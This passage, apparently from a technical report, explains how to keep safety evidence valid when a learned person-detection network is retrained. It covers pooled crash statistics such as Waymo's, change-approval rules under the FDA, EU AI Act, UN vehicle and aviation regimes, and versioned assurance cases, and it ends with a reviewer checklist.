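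The supplier can also limit what the update changes by leaving the old network unchanged, running the new one beside it, and stopping the vehicle if either detects a person. In the test of 1,000,000 images, the pair would miss only the 30 people whom both networks miss. The old network alone would miss everyone the pair misses, so the pair is no worse at detecting people, however good the old network was. Salako and colleagues use the same reasoning for an added safety monitor. Some doubt remains, for example because two networks sharing a processor might delay each other. The vehicles would also make more needless stops. If the factory already has a good record, adding the new network is still easier to defend than replacing the old one.

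### Pooling releases: Waymo's record

Waymo often changes the software in its driverless taxis. The fleet's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles amounts to about 182 crashes over its 271.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers, at 3.77 per million, would have had about 1,023 over the same distance.

Those miles come from successive releases, so the published rate is an average:

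pooled rate = (m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + … + mₖλₖ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

Here each m is the mileage of one release and each λ is its crash rate. Zhao and colleagues put Waymo's autonomous driving of every kind at only a little over 20 million miles in 2020, so recent years dominate the average. Even so, we can infer little from the average about the release now on the road. Suppose all the other releases had the usual 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and this one had driven 5 million miles at five times that rate, 3.35, which is almost as bad as human drivers. The pooled rate would rise only to 0.72.

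A new release can soon produce its own evidence about injuries. If it drove 3 million miles with two injury crashes, its rate would be below 2.1 per million miles with 95% classical confidence, well under the human figure. Showing that it is no worse than Waymo's own average is much harder. That would take about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash, and a release exactly as good as the average would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. For deaths, a single release would need hundreds of millions of miles.

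The pooled record is better evidence about Waymo's way of developing, checking and approving software. Littlewood and colleagues describe the statistical model behind this kind of inference, which treats each release's failure rate as a draw from one unknown distribution that depends on the developer's process. Experience with past releases narrows down that distribution, which then gives a prior for the next release. They point out two weaknesses. An assessor has to specify beliefs about the distribution itself, and the past releases must be similar enough to the new one, which is hard to demonstrate for software.

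The model also needs separate results for each release. If 40 releases with equal mileage have a pooled rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they could all have had that rate, or 36 could have had a rate of 0.4 and the other four a rate of 3.1. In the second case, one release in ten has more than four times the pooled rate. Salako and Muhammad include the software version in their definition of an operational slice, and logs organized by slice would let an auditor tell the two cases apart.

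Waymo's record therefore supports a strong claim that its past releases, on average, caused far fewer injuries than human drivers would have. It also gives an assessor a reason to start with a fairly high θ for injuries when assessing the next release. How high depends on how much the releases varied, which cannot be determined from the pooled total.

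## When an update needs new approval

The factory's operator can decide whether to trust a retrained classifier. The maker of a medical device, a car or an aircraft may also need a regulator's agreement, because the regulator approved a particular design and retraining changes it. Requiring a full review after every retraining would give makers a reason to keep old versions with known faults, but if full reviews were never required, the product in use could gradually become one that no regulator had examined.

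### One retrained network in several products

Suppose the factory's supplier also sells its network in a self-driving X-ray machine that moves between hospital wards, in a driverless car, and in an aircraft system that warns pilots of people on the runway. Regulators have approved all three products for use by day and by night. The supplier retrains the network with extra night images and changes nothing else, so the architecture, camera, threshold and purpose stay the same. It then tests both versions on 1,000,000 images, each with a person in the path:

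| Images | Old version's misses | New version's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 by day | 30 | 36 |
| 500,000 at night | 70 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The new version is clearly better at night, and its six extra misses by day could easily be chance. But if these rates are accurate, a hospital where only 5% of demands occur at night would see about 71 people missed per million with the new version, compared with 64 with the old one. A regulator therefore cannot judge the update from its description or its better total.

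### Medical devices in the United States

American manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the device. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can make the planned changes without another submission.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. It applies to components that update themselves and to components that people retrain and release by hand, as the factory's supplier does. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding.

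| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes | Example for the X-ray machine |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether every device gets the same version | Retraining on new images from the same camera model, twice a year, with one version for all hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test against criteria fixed in advance, and install the update | Test images from hospitals that supplied no training data, with limits on misses by day and at night |
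| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect | Whether better detection at night costs detections by day or causes needless stops |

The FDA's examples of suitable changes include retraining on new data with the same type and range of input signal. The night images qualify because the FDA had already authorised the X-ray machine for dark wards. If it had authorised the machine only for lit corridors, the images would have extended the range of inputs, and the plan would have needed to cover that extension separately.

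The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms. The retrained software must still detect dangerous changes in a patient as well as the original device did, within a margin fixed in advance. If the X-ray machine's plan allowed at most 10 more daytime misses per million than the original's 60, the new version's measured rate of 72 would exceed the limit, and the supplier could not release it under the plan, however much better it was at night.

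Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, is a locked model that was updated this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity (the share of cases it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also checked that results for each subgroup were not worse than the previous version's by more than an allowed margin.

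A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to the device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for) too hard to assess in advance. A significant change probably needs a new submission if the plan does not describe it or if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. Changes to the plan generally need one too. Releasing a change that needs a submission without authorisation can make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction. Minor changes that never required a submission stay outside the plan, and the manufacturer only needs to document them.

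Few manufacturers use these plans:

- *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.
- Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*, by a consultancy, counts 30 among 295 clearances in 2025, or 10%. The two counts may define devices differently, so they do not prove a decline.
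- RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, whose authors call the low use a "missed opportunity".

A complete count would have to cover the 1,614 authorisations that *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found on the FDA's list up to June 2026.

Service data can trigger retraining under a plan, for example when the manufacturer observes drift. The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they release new versions. But each new version still needs to go through the protocol's tests, even if the old version performed well in service.

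The main text of the guidance has no separate route for urgent fixes, although it prompts manufacturers to consider when they would return devices to a previous version. Separate FDA guidance from 2017 lets makers of many moderate-risk devices restore a device to its cleared specification without a new submission. That helps with a corrupted file or a programming error, but it is harder to apply to a network that never detected people carrying reflective panels, because retraining would give it a new ability.

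### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market) must ensure that it undergoes a conformity assessment before release. Depending on the product, the provider or an independent body carries out the assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains when a later change requires a new assessment.

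Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness, or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change.

Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented. The exemption covers systems that continue to learn after release, which seems to exclude a frozen network. But the general definition in Article 3(23) already leaves out foreseen and planned changes to any system. The supplier of a frozen network can therefore plan its retraining in the initial assessment too, relying on that definition instead of the exemption.

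If the X-ray machine's first assessment covered periodic retraining and the night update stayed within the limits it set on the results, the update would probably not be a substantial modification. Without such a plan, the supplier would have to decide whether the update affected compliance. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a recruitment system is retrained on the latest 12 months of applications and its accuracy might shift slightly between demographic groups. It treats the case as ambiguous and recommends that the European Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

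Even after a substantial modification, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to CERRE's summary of the Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules. This saves a lot of work when a manufacturer replaces a guard on a machine, but less when it retrains a network, because any of the network's outputs may have changed.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties where product law already gives equal protection. The deadline for these measures is 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's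 *AI Act Documents*.

Cars and aircraft are largely outside this system. *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the proposed amendment, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products under those sectors' laws, and Article 43 is not among them. The factory's vehicles count as machinery. CERRE notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, defines substantial modification similarly.

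Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but it does not specify how much failure-free service would support a claim about a new version. If a provider finds that its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system immediately. An urgent correction can still be a substantial modification and so need a new assessment. Article 46 allows national authorities to permit temporary use before that assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health.

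### Road vehicles

Many countries approve each type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs how manufacturers update software in approved types. The manufacturer needs an audited process for managing updates. For each update, it must record whether the change affects an approved system, adds or alters a function, or affects anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

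The regulation has no special category for retrained networks. The driverless car's night update changes how well an approved system detects pedestrians, so the manufacturer could hardly record it as having no effect.

Regulation No. 156 also uses an identification number, the RXSWIN, to link software to an approval. The number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two networks with different parameters could have the same number. Anyone counting failure-free miles for one frozen network needs the manufacturer's detailed register of software versions instead.

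The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation No. 185. Countries have six months after formal notification to object, so the regulation could not have entered into force by early December.

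The new regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting so that authorities can assess how the vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). As with Waymo's record, the reports would provide more evidence about the night update if they gave separate results for each version of the network.

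The UN group has not decided how large a change requires new approval. GlobalAutoRegs shows that in May 2026 the group listed "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of in-service monitoring among its future work, and that guidance on interpreting the regulation was still a draft in September, with a vote expected in March 2027.

If an over-the-air update fails to install, Regulation No. 156 requires the vehicle to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The regulation doesn't exempt urgent fixes from approval. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous fault in the retrained network might therefore switch off the driverless function before seeking approval for the repair.

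### Aircraft

An aircraft's type certificate covers its approved design. European and American rules classify changes to that design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs fuller review. In Europe, an approved design organisation can classify changes and approve minor ones itself, under procedures that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has checked.

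The night update is meant to make detection more reliable, so the supplier would struggle to call it minor unless the runway warning had little bearing on safety. EASA's guidance treats a change to the code of the two most critical classes of software as major if a failure could be serious. The exception is a change that only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. A network's weights are also called parameters, but nobody has verified every combination of values they might take, so the exception should not cover retraining.

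Rules written specifically for learned components are still in preparation:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Bearing on a frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposal published on 10 November 2025 | Would add detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Published on 3 June 2026 as guidance in development | Continues from Issue 2, which covered models trained offline and frozen at approval |
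| The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* | Published in 2024 as a plan, not a rule | Separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing |

Under the FAA's distinction, the night update is the easier case because engineers can test the finished network before anyone flies with it. The distinction does not make the old version's evidence apply to the new one.

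In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". On that view, the night images are part of the design, so changing them changes the design even if the architecture stays the same. EASA also lists configuration control and performance monitoring as evidence, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drift after deployment.

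Service history can support some of the software objectives, as it already does for conventional programs. When a problem is urgent, authorities can issue an airworthiness directive that grounds aircraft, restricts their use or requires a repair. In November 2025 EASA issued an emergency directive about a flight-control computer in the Airbus A320 family, and most of the affected aircraft could comply by returning to earlier software. A maker of learned components can respond as quickly only if it has kept an approved older version whose faults are tolerable.

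### The regimes compared

| Question | US medical devices | EU AI Act | UN vehicle rules | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change? | The manufacturer, using its authorised plan | The provider, though an authority can disagree | The manufacturer, under an audited process | The design organisation, under rules set by the authority |
| What evidence does the update need? | Tests and pass marks fixed in the plan | Proof that it stays within the planned limits, or a new assessment | A record of its effects, and a safety case for driverless systems | Proof that the changed design meets the certification requirements |
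| Does service evidence count? | It can trigger retraining but does not replace tests | Monitoring is compulsory, but its weight is not defined | Reports inform the assessment of driverless systems | It can support some software objectives |
| How do urgent fixes work? | Rollback, or restoring the cleared specification | Immediate correction or withdrawal, with reassessment if the fix is substantial | No exemption from approval | Airworthiness directives, often with temporary limits |
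| What happens to the night update? | Allowed if the plan covers it and every test is passed | Probably allowed if planned, otherwise uncertain | Probably needs an extended approval | Probably a major change |

In all four regimes the maker classifies the change first, although it has a commercial interest in the answer. None of the regimes sets a number of failure-free demands after which a retrained network would qualify. A supplier can still use the proven-in-use routes and statistical methods described earlier, but only to support the evidence each regulator requires.

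### For and against approving changes in advance

The best argument for advance approval is that it lets manufacturers repair faults. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the paperwork and cost of new European assessments often lead manufacturers to sell a static model, even though drift gradually makes it less accurate. The proposed reform would add American-style plans to the EU's medical device law.

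Planning the tests in advance also makes them more trustworthy, because the manufacturer cannot choose an easier one after seeing the results. Stopping rules for a staged release are set in advance for the same reason.

The main difficulty is deciding how broad a plan should be. *The proposed reform* points out that plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate. The factory's supplier would not have listed reflective panels in advance. A general entry such as "retraining on new images from the same camera" would have covered the repair but also hundreds of other updates, so the regulator would know little about what it had approved. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act does not settle how detailed the description must be. CERRE adds that providers have a strategic choice about how widely to define their first assessment.

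With advance approval, the regulator also may not see the test results before an update is released. The manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether its own product passed, and it can test another candidate if one fails. If each of 20 equally unsuitable candidates has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In its guidance, the FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will keep developers from learning about test data that is reused.

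Advance approval suits the night update because the supplier can describe the new data and test the result by day and at night. It is much less suitable for an update that extends a product's use to new conditions, where neither the supplier nor the regulator yet knows which tests matter.

### How small permitted changes add up

Suppose a plan allows each new version to miss up to 10 more people per million than the version before it. The original misses 60, and the limit for safe use is the factory's target of 100. In the worst case, five permitted updates would take the network past the target:

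| Version | Misses per million | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | | |
| First update | 70 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second update | 80 | Allowed | Too many |
| Third update | 90 | Allowed | Too many |
| Fourth update | 100 | Allowed | Too many |
| Fifth update | 110 | Allowed | Too many |

Testing against both the original and the previous version, as the FDA recommends, can prevent this if the plan sets a limit for both comparisons and applies it to important subgroups. Fibresolve's overall targets were those of the original, but the developers compared its subgroup performance with the previous version. For the first update, the previous version is the original. If the developers used the same comparison for later updates, performance in a subgroup could get slightly worse each time.

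As a related safeguard, American law requires that a device entering the market by comparison with an older one, called a predicate, be compared with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan. But once the FDA clears a new submission that includes those changes, the changed device can become a predicate itself. The FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate, so the baseline can move without anyone re-examining each change.

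Small differences also take many test images to measure. If two equally good versions disagree on about 100 images per million, the supplier needs about 6 million test images for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% classical confidence, that the new version misses at most 10 more people per million images than the old one. A supplier with fewer images will want a wider allowed margin, and wider margins add up faster over successive updates.

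Frequent updates also create more chances for a serious mistake. If 1 update in 20 makes the network worse, and updates are independent, a supplier that updates monthly has a 46% chance of releasing at least one such update in a year. Later retraining may correct the problem, but until then people share the aisles with machines running the worse version.

To compare every version with the original, the supplier must keep the original in working order, with its pre-processing and compiled code, and run it on fresh images. Otherwise the comparison would depend on old test images that no longer resemble current use. The factory could reasonably set limits relative to the first accepted version, for both day and night, and require a full review after a fixed number of updates even if each one has passed.

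A change to one product can also affect others. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now corresponds to a different group of patients, so the ward alarm may perform worse although nobody has changed it. No system has had a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should test them together.

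## Keeping the assurance case accurate through change

The factory's operator has to know which parts of its assurance case an update undermines, whether or not the update needs a regulator's approval. This is hard to find out if the case is one long report, because a conclusion near the end may depend on a camera named only at the beginning. The operator can make this easier by writing the case as a set of small claims and labeling each piece of evidence with the version it came from.

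### A small case for the factory

Suppose configuration C1 consists of the classifier's first network, N1, its camera, K1, and the rest of the recorded settings. The operator fixed the length of the trial at 75,000 demands. Staff recorded no real missed stops, and they recorded all 36 misses that engineers planted to test the staff.

The top claim might read: "In this factory's aisles, on the present shifts and at no more than 2 metres per second, C1 misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000, with 95% classical confidence." Four sub-claims support it:

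| Sub-claim | Evidence and its stamp | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration: every vehicle ran C1 during the count and still does | File hashes, replay results and camera checks; N1, K1, January to September | A different hash or camera, or an unexplained replay mismatch |
| Operational profile: each situation occurs about as often as it did during the count | Weekly counts from ceiling cameras; this factory, January to September | 20 or more people crouching in dim light in one week |
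| Failure detection: staff record at least 90% of misses | 36 planted misses, all recorded; N1, K1, second edition of the labelling rule, June | A planted miss that nobody records |
| Statistical bound: the count supports the target | Log of 75,000 encounters with no recorded miss; N1, K1, second edition of the labelling rule | Two misses found on rechecking the log, or proof that many encounters were not independent |

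The last column lists what Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a series of missed stops. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as a broken log.

A stamp should name everything the evidence depends on, and nothing else. The ceiling cameras' counts depend on neither the network nor the vehicles' cameras, so their stamp names only the place and the dates. If the operator stamped every document "C1", any change would appear to invalidate all of them.

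The operator should also record how much margin each claim has. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error each for the audit and the count, the evidence supports a miss rate of about 1 in 18,000. If staff had overlooked one of the 36 planted misses, the audit would support a detection rate of only about 85%. The sub-claim would fail, but the top claim would still hold because the count would support a miss rate of 1 in 17,000. With a perfect audit, the supported miss rate would be about 1 in 12,000 if the log contained one miss and 1 in 9,400 if it contained two. The top claim would fail with two.

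### Two changes worked through the case

Suppose the camera's manufacturer stops making K1, and the supplier fits K2 without changing the parameters. In a separate case, the supplier keeps K1 but replaces N1 with a retrained network, N2.

| Part of the case | New camera, same parameters | Retrained network, same camera |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters match the record | Kept | Withdrawn, and replaced by N2's hash |
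| The camera matches the record | Withdrawn, and replaced by K2's details | Kept |
| Vehicles reproduce the reference outputs | Kept, but this does not test the camera | Re-tested against new reference outputs |
| People, postures and lighting are as before | Kept | Kept |
| The network receives similar images | Re-tested with both cameras side by side | Kept |
| Staff record at least 90% of misses | Re-tested with clips from K2 | Re-tested with the kinds of error N2 makes |
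| The count supports the target | Withdrawn for vehicles with K2 | Withdrawn for vehicles with N2 |

A replay test can be misleading for the third row: it feeds stored frames to the vehicle at a point after the camera, so a vehicle with the wrong lens would still pass.

The camera change leaves the operator with less usable evidence on the first day, even though it looks smaller. Engineers can replay the 75,000 recorded encounters through N2, but those recordings cannot show what K2 would have captured.

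Engineers could mount both cameras on each vehicle and count how often the classifier's decisions differ. If they split the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the audit, the old count and the comparison, they would need about 105,000 live encounters without a disagreement to carry the old record over. A new count with K2 would need only about 41,000 demands without a recorded miss. A short side-by-side test is still worthwhile because it can quickly reveal a bad camera.

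The operator could then make these statements on the first day:

- **New camera:** "The network is identical to the one that handled 75,000 demands with K1 without a recorded miss. With K2 it has passed 300 staged encounters, which support a miss rate below 1 in 100 in the staged conditions, with 95% classical confidence."
- **Retrained network:** "N2 missed nobody in recordings of 75,000 encounters, which it did not see in training. This supports a miss rate below 1 in 25,000 on such recordings, with 95% classical confidence. N2 has handled no demands in service."

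Neither statement means that the new configuration has met the target in service. The second also depends on encounters that the old network cut short by stopping the vehicle. If the operator cautiously counted just ten of these as misses, the recordings would support a claim of only about 1 in 4,400.

The original top claim still applies to vehicles that run C1, so the factory needs a separate claim for each configuration during a staged release. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the operator must check that different versions are safe alongside one another. An N1 vehicle might react too late if the N2 vehicle ahead of it brakes earlier than an N1 vehicle would.

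*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing a contract that states what a learned component assumes about its inputs and what its outputs should satisfy. It also recommends giving the contract its own version and revising it along with the model and its data. In the factory, images from the new camera may not meet the contract's assumptions, and the retrained network's outputs may no longer satisfy the contract.

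### Tracing a change to the evidence it affects

In change-impact analysis, engineers follow links from whatever changed to the claims that depend on it. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, apply this to a driverless factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking, a product very like the factory's. They attach tags such as "braking distance" to each assumption and piece of evidence and, where possible, express these items as measurements or logical formulas. Software can then search for the affected items and test whether they still hold.

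One of their formulas treats needless stops as harmless to the vehicle behind only if that vehicle stays at least its own maximum braking distance back. If the factory starts loading its vehicles more heavily, they will take longer to stop, and this assumption may no longer hold. A search for "braking distance" would find the assumption, even though nobody had changed the classifier.

If all the evidence still holds after the change, the engineers update the stored values and close the task. Cheng and colleagues suggest they might also repeat some tests, in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence no longer holds, the engineers try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If they cannot, people may have to restructure the case.

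Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that highlights invalid evidence in red, but they report no results from a working factory. The method's main weakness is that it finds only the links somebody has recorded. The radar manufacturer that did not know its product relied on GPS would not have tagged anything "GPS".

*Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a next step after this analysis, which is to choose the cheapest set of evidence that supports the required claims after a software change. The method takes as given which evidence still applies, which is the hardest question after retraining.

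### Marking claims to reuse, revise or recheck

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, automate more of the analysis. After a change, their method gives each claim one of three marks. "Reuse" means that the support still holds, "revise" that it does not, and "recheck" that the software cannot tell. The analysis has two passes:

1. Working down from the top claim, the software checks whether each step of reasoning is still complete. If engineers wrote a step by hand instead of using a formal template, it marks that step and everything below it "recheck".
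2. Working up from the evidence, it gives each claim the worst mark found among its sub-claims and the reasoning that joins them. "Revise" is worse than "recheck", which is worse than "reuse".

The researchers tried this on part of a case for a family of drug infusion pumps, using a model from an earlier research project. They added a programmable infusion rate and changed the display. The software marked the case "reuse" for pumps without a display and "recheck" for existing designs with one. For pumps with the programmable rate, it marked the case "revise" because the new function introduced an alarm the case did not cover. The trial involved no learned component and no pumps in service.

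Taking the worst mark prevents three sound sub-claims from hiding a broken one, but the marks don't show how much margin a claim has. If the factory's audit showed that staff notice 85% of misses instead of 90%, the method would mark the top claim "revise" even though the evidence would still support it. The software would also need a way to check whether a result for N1 still holds for N2. Otherwise, the engineers would have to rerun the tests anyway.

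### Marking evidence to supply later

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels for claims whose evidence is missing or out of date. A claim can carry a "deferred evidence" label, a threshold for reopening it and an estimate of what new evidence would cost. After a change, engineers classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain and decide which evidence to replace first. When the new evidence arrives, they change the label and increase the claim's version number.

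This suits the factory's first day with N2. The operator could label the top claim "deferred" and write "41,000 demands in service without a recorded miss" beside it, so that anyone reading the case would know what was missing. The label must also limit what the vehicles may do in the meantime, or people will come to treat the deferred claim as approved.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. Whenever an engineer saves a file of formal requirements, their software reruns a model checker, which analyses a mathematical model of the system, and regenerates that part of the assurance case. They demonstrated it on an illustrative scenario with a nuclear inspection robot and added the labels by hand. They leave in-service monitoring, updates and learned components to future work.

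### Templates and comparisons between versions

Bloomfield and colleagues' template for adaptation and change focuses more on how an organisation manages change. It has three branches: the agreed changes are adequate, engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation's arrangements can cope with further change. The second branch treats changes to learned and conventional parts separately. Ordinary change control might be enough for a new bracket at the factory, but N2 would also need regression tests to check that what worked before still works.

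The template keeps a doubt visible when the new tests do not fully resolve it. Engineers using it also identify early which evidence a change will require, so they can arrange to collect it. Factory engineers who wait until N2 is running may find that nobody kept the recordings they need for the replay.

Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed elements of their templates at two workshops with defence staff and outside experts, and left a fuller evaluation to later work. The workshops could show whether the templates' questions are sensible, but not whether using them would catch faults in a changing product.

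*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The pattern combines a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version or another system, and monitoring results that stay within limits set in advance. The comparison must show no statistically significant decline on safety tests.

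That last condition is too weak for the factory. Suppose N1 misses 1 person in 10,000, N2 misses 1 in 1,000, and the supplier tests both on the same 1,000 encounters. N2 would miss one person on average, and an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between them more than 99% of the time. If the supplier instead had to show that N2 stayed within a fixed margin, as in an approval plan, 1,000 encounters would be too few to support the claim.

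Lee and colleagues' case study tested a different pattern by comparing an AI-human pair of reviewers with a pair of humans on 200 synthetic government tenders. The AI-human pair was inconsistent in 2.8% of decisions and the human pair in 3.0%, a difference of less than half a tender over the 200. The study shows how to set out a comparative claim, but it does not test the pattern for updates.

### How maintained cases go wrong

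*Editing the case to fit a release date.* Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that many people in the car industry leave the safety argument until the other work is done. They also cite a warning that teams who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. In the factory, N2 might reach its planned release date with only 25,000 demands. Even with no recorded misses and a perfect audit, these support a rate of about 1 in 6,100. Someone could make the case consistent by changing the target to 1 in 6,000, but the vehicles would be no safer. Loba and colleagues recommend developing the argument and the system together from the start. The operator should also fix the target and operating domain before the count begins, and have an independent assessor approve any later change to them.

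Automatic regeneration keeps the numbers in a case up to date, but people still need to read the case to check that the numbers mean what they appear to mean. If a logging fault hid every miss while still counting encounters, the factory's figure would look better each night. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI tools may now select or summarise the evidence, and that systems may change too quickly for people to maintain their cases by hand. It recommends tracking which evidence such tools generated and which events invalidate it. The operator could also test whether people read the case carefully, for example by putting a wrong hash in a practice copy every few months and seeing whether anyone reports it.

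*Leaving old evidence under a new version number.* An engineer may copy C1's case, replace "N1" with "N2" throughout and upload the new test results, but leave the June audit in place. The document will then look complete, although the audit used the kinds of error N1 made. Software can catch the most obvious cases by comparing stamps and dates, since no test of N2 can be older than N2. People should decide whether evidence from N1 still applies. If they reuse it, they should keep its original stamp.

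If each version is compared only with the last, a slow decline can go undetected even when no approval plan allows a margin for it. Suppose a network misses 50 people per million and each of five updates increases that rate by 15%. The final version will miss about 100 per million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first 15% increase, using separate samples and a 5% false alarm rate, the supplier would need about 12 million test encounters for each version. Detecting the difference between the original and the fifth update would take only about 370,000 for each.

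### A checklist for reviewers

1. Read the top claim alone. It should name one configuration, an operating domain, a target and a confidence level, and state whether the confidence is classical or Bayesian.
2. Compare the target and domain with those in the previous case. If either has changed, find out who changed it, when, and whether they had already seen the results.
3. Choose one vehicle and check its hashes, camera and threshold against the configuration record.
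4. Choose three pieces of evidence and trace each one to its raw data. The version in the data should match the stamp.
5. For any evidence from an earlier version, look for a written reason why it still applies. "Only the camera changed" is not enough.
6. Check that every sub-claim has an observation that would defeat it, and that somebody is looking for that observation.
7. Recalculate the statistical bound from the number of demands, recorded misses and planted misses.
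8. List the claims marked "deferred". Each should have a deadline, an owner and a limit on use until the evidence arrives.
9. Look for a comparison with the first accepted version as well as the last one, with separate results for difficult situations.
10. Ask for an example of a change that made the operator withdraw a claim. If there have been many updates and no withdrawals, examine the most recent update in detail.
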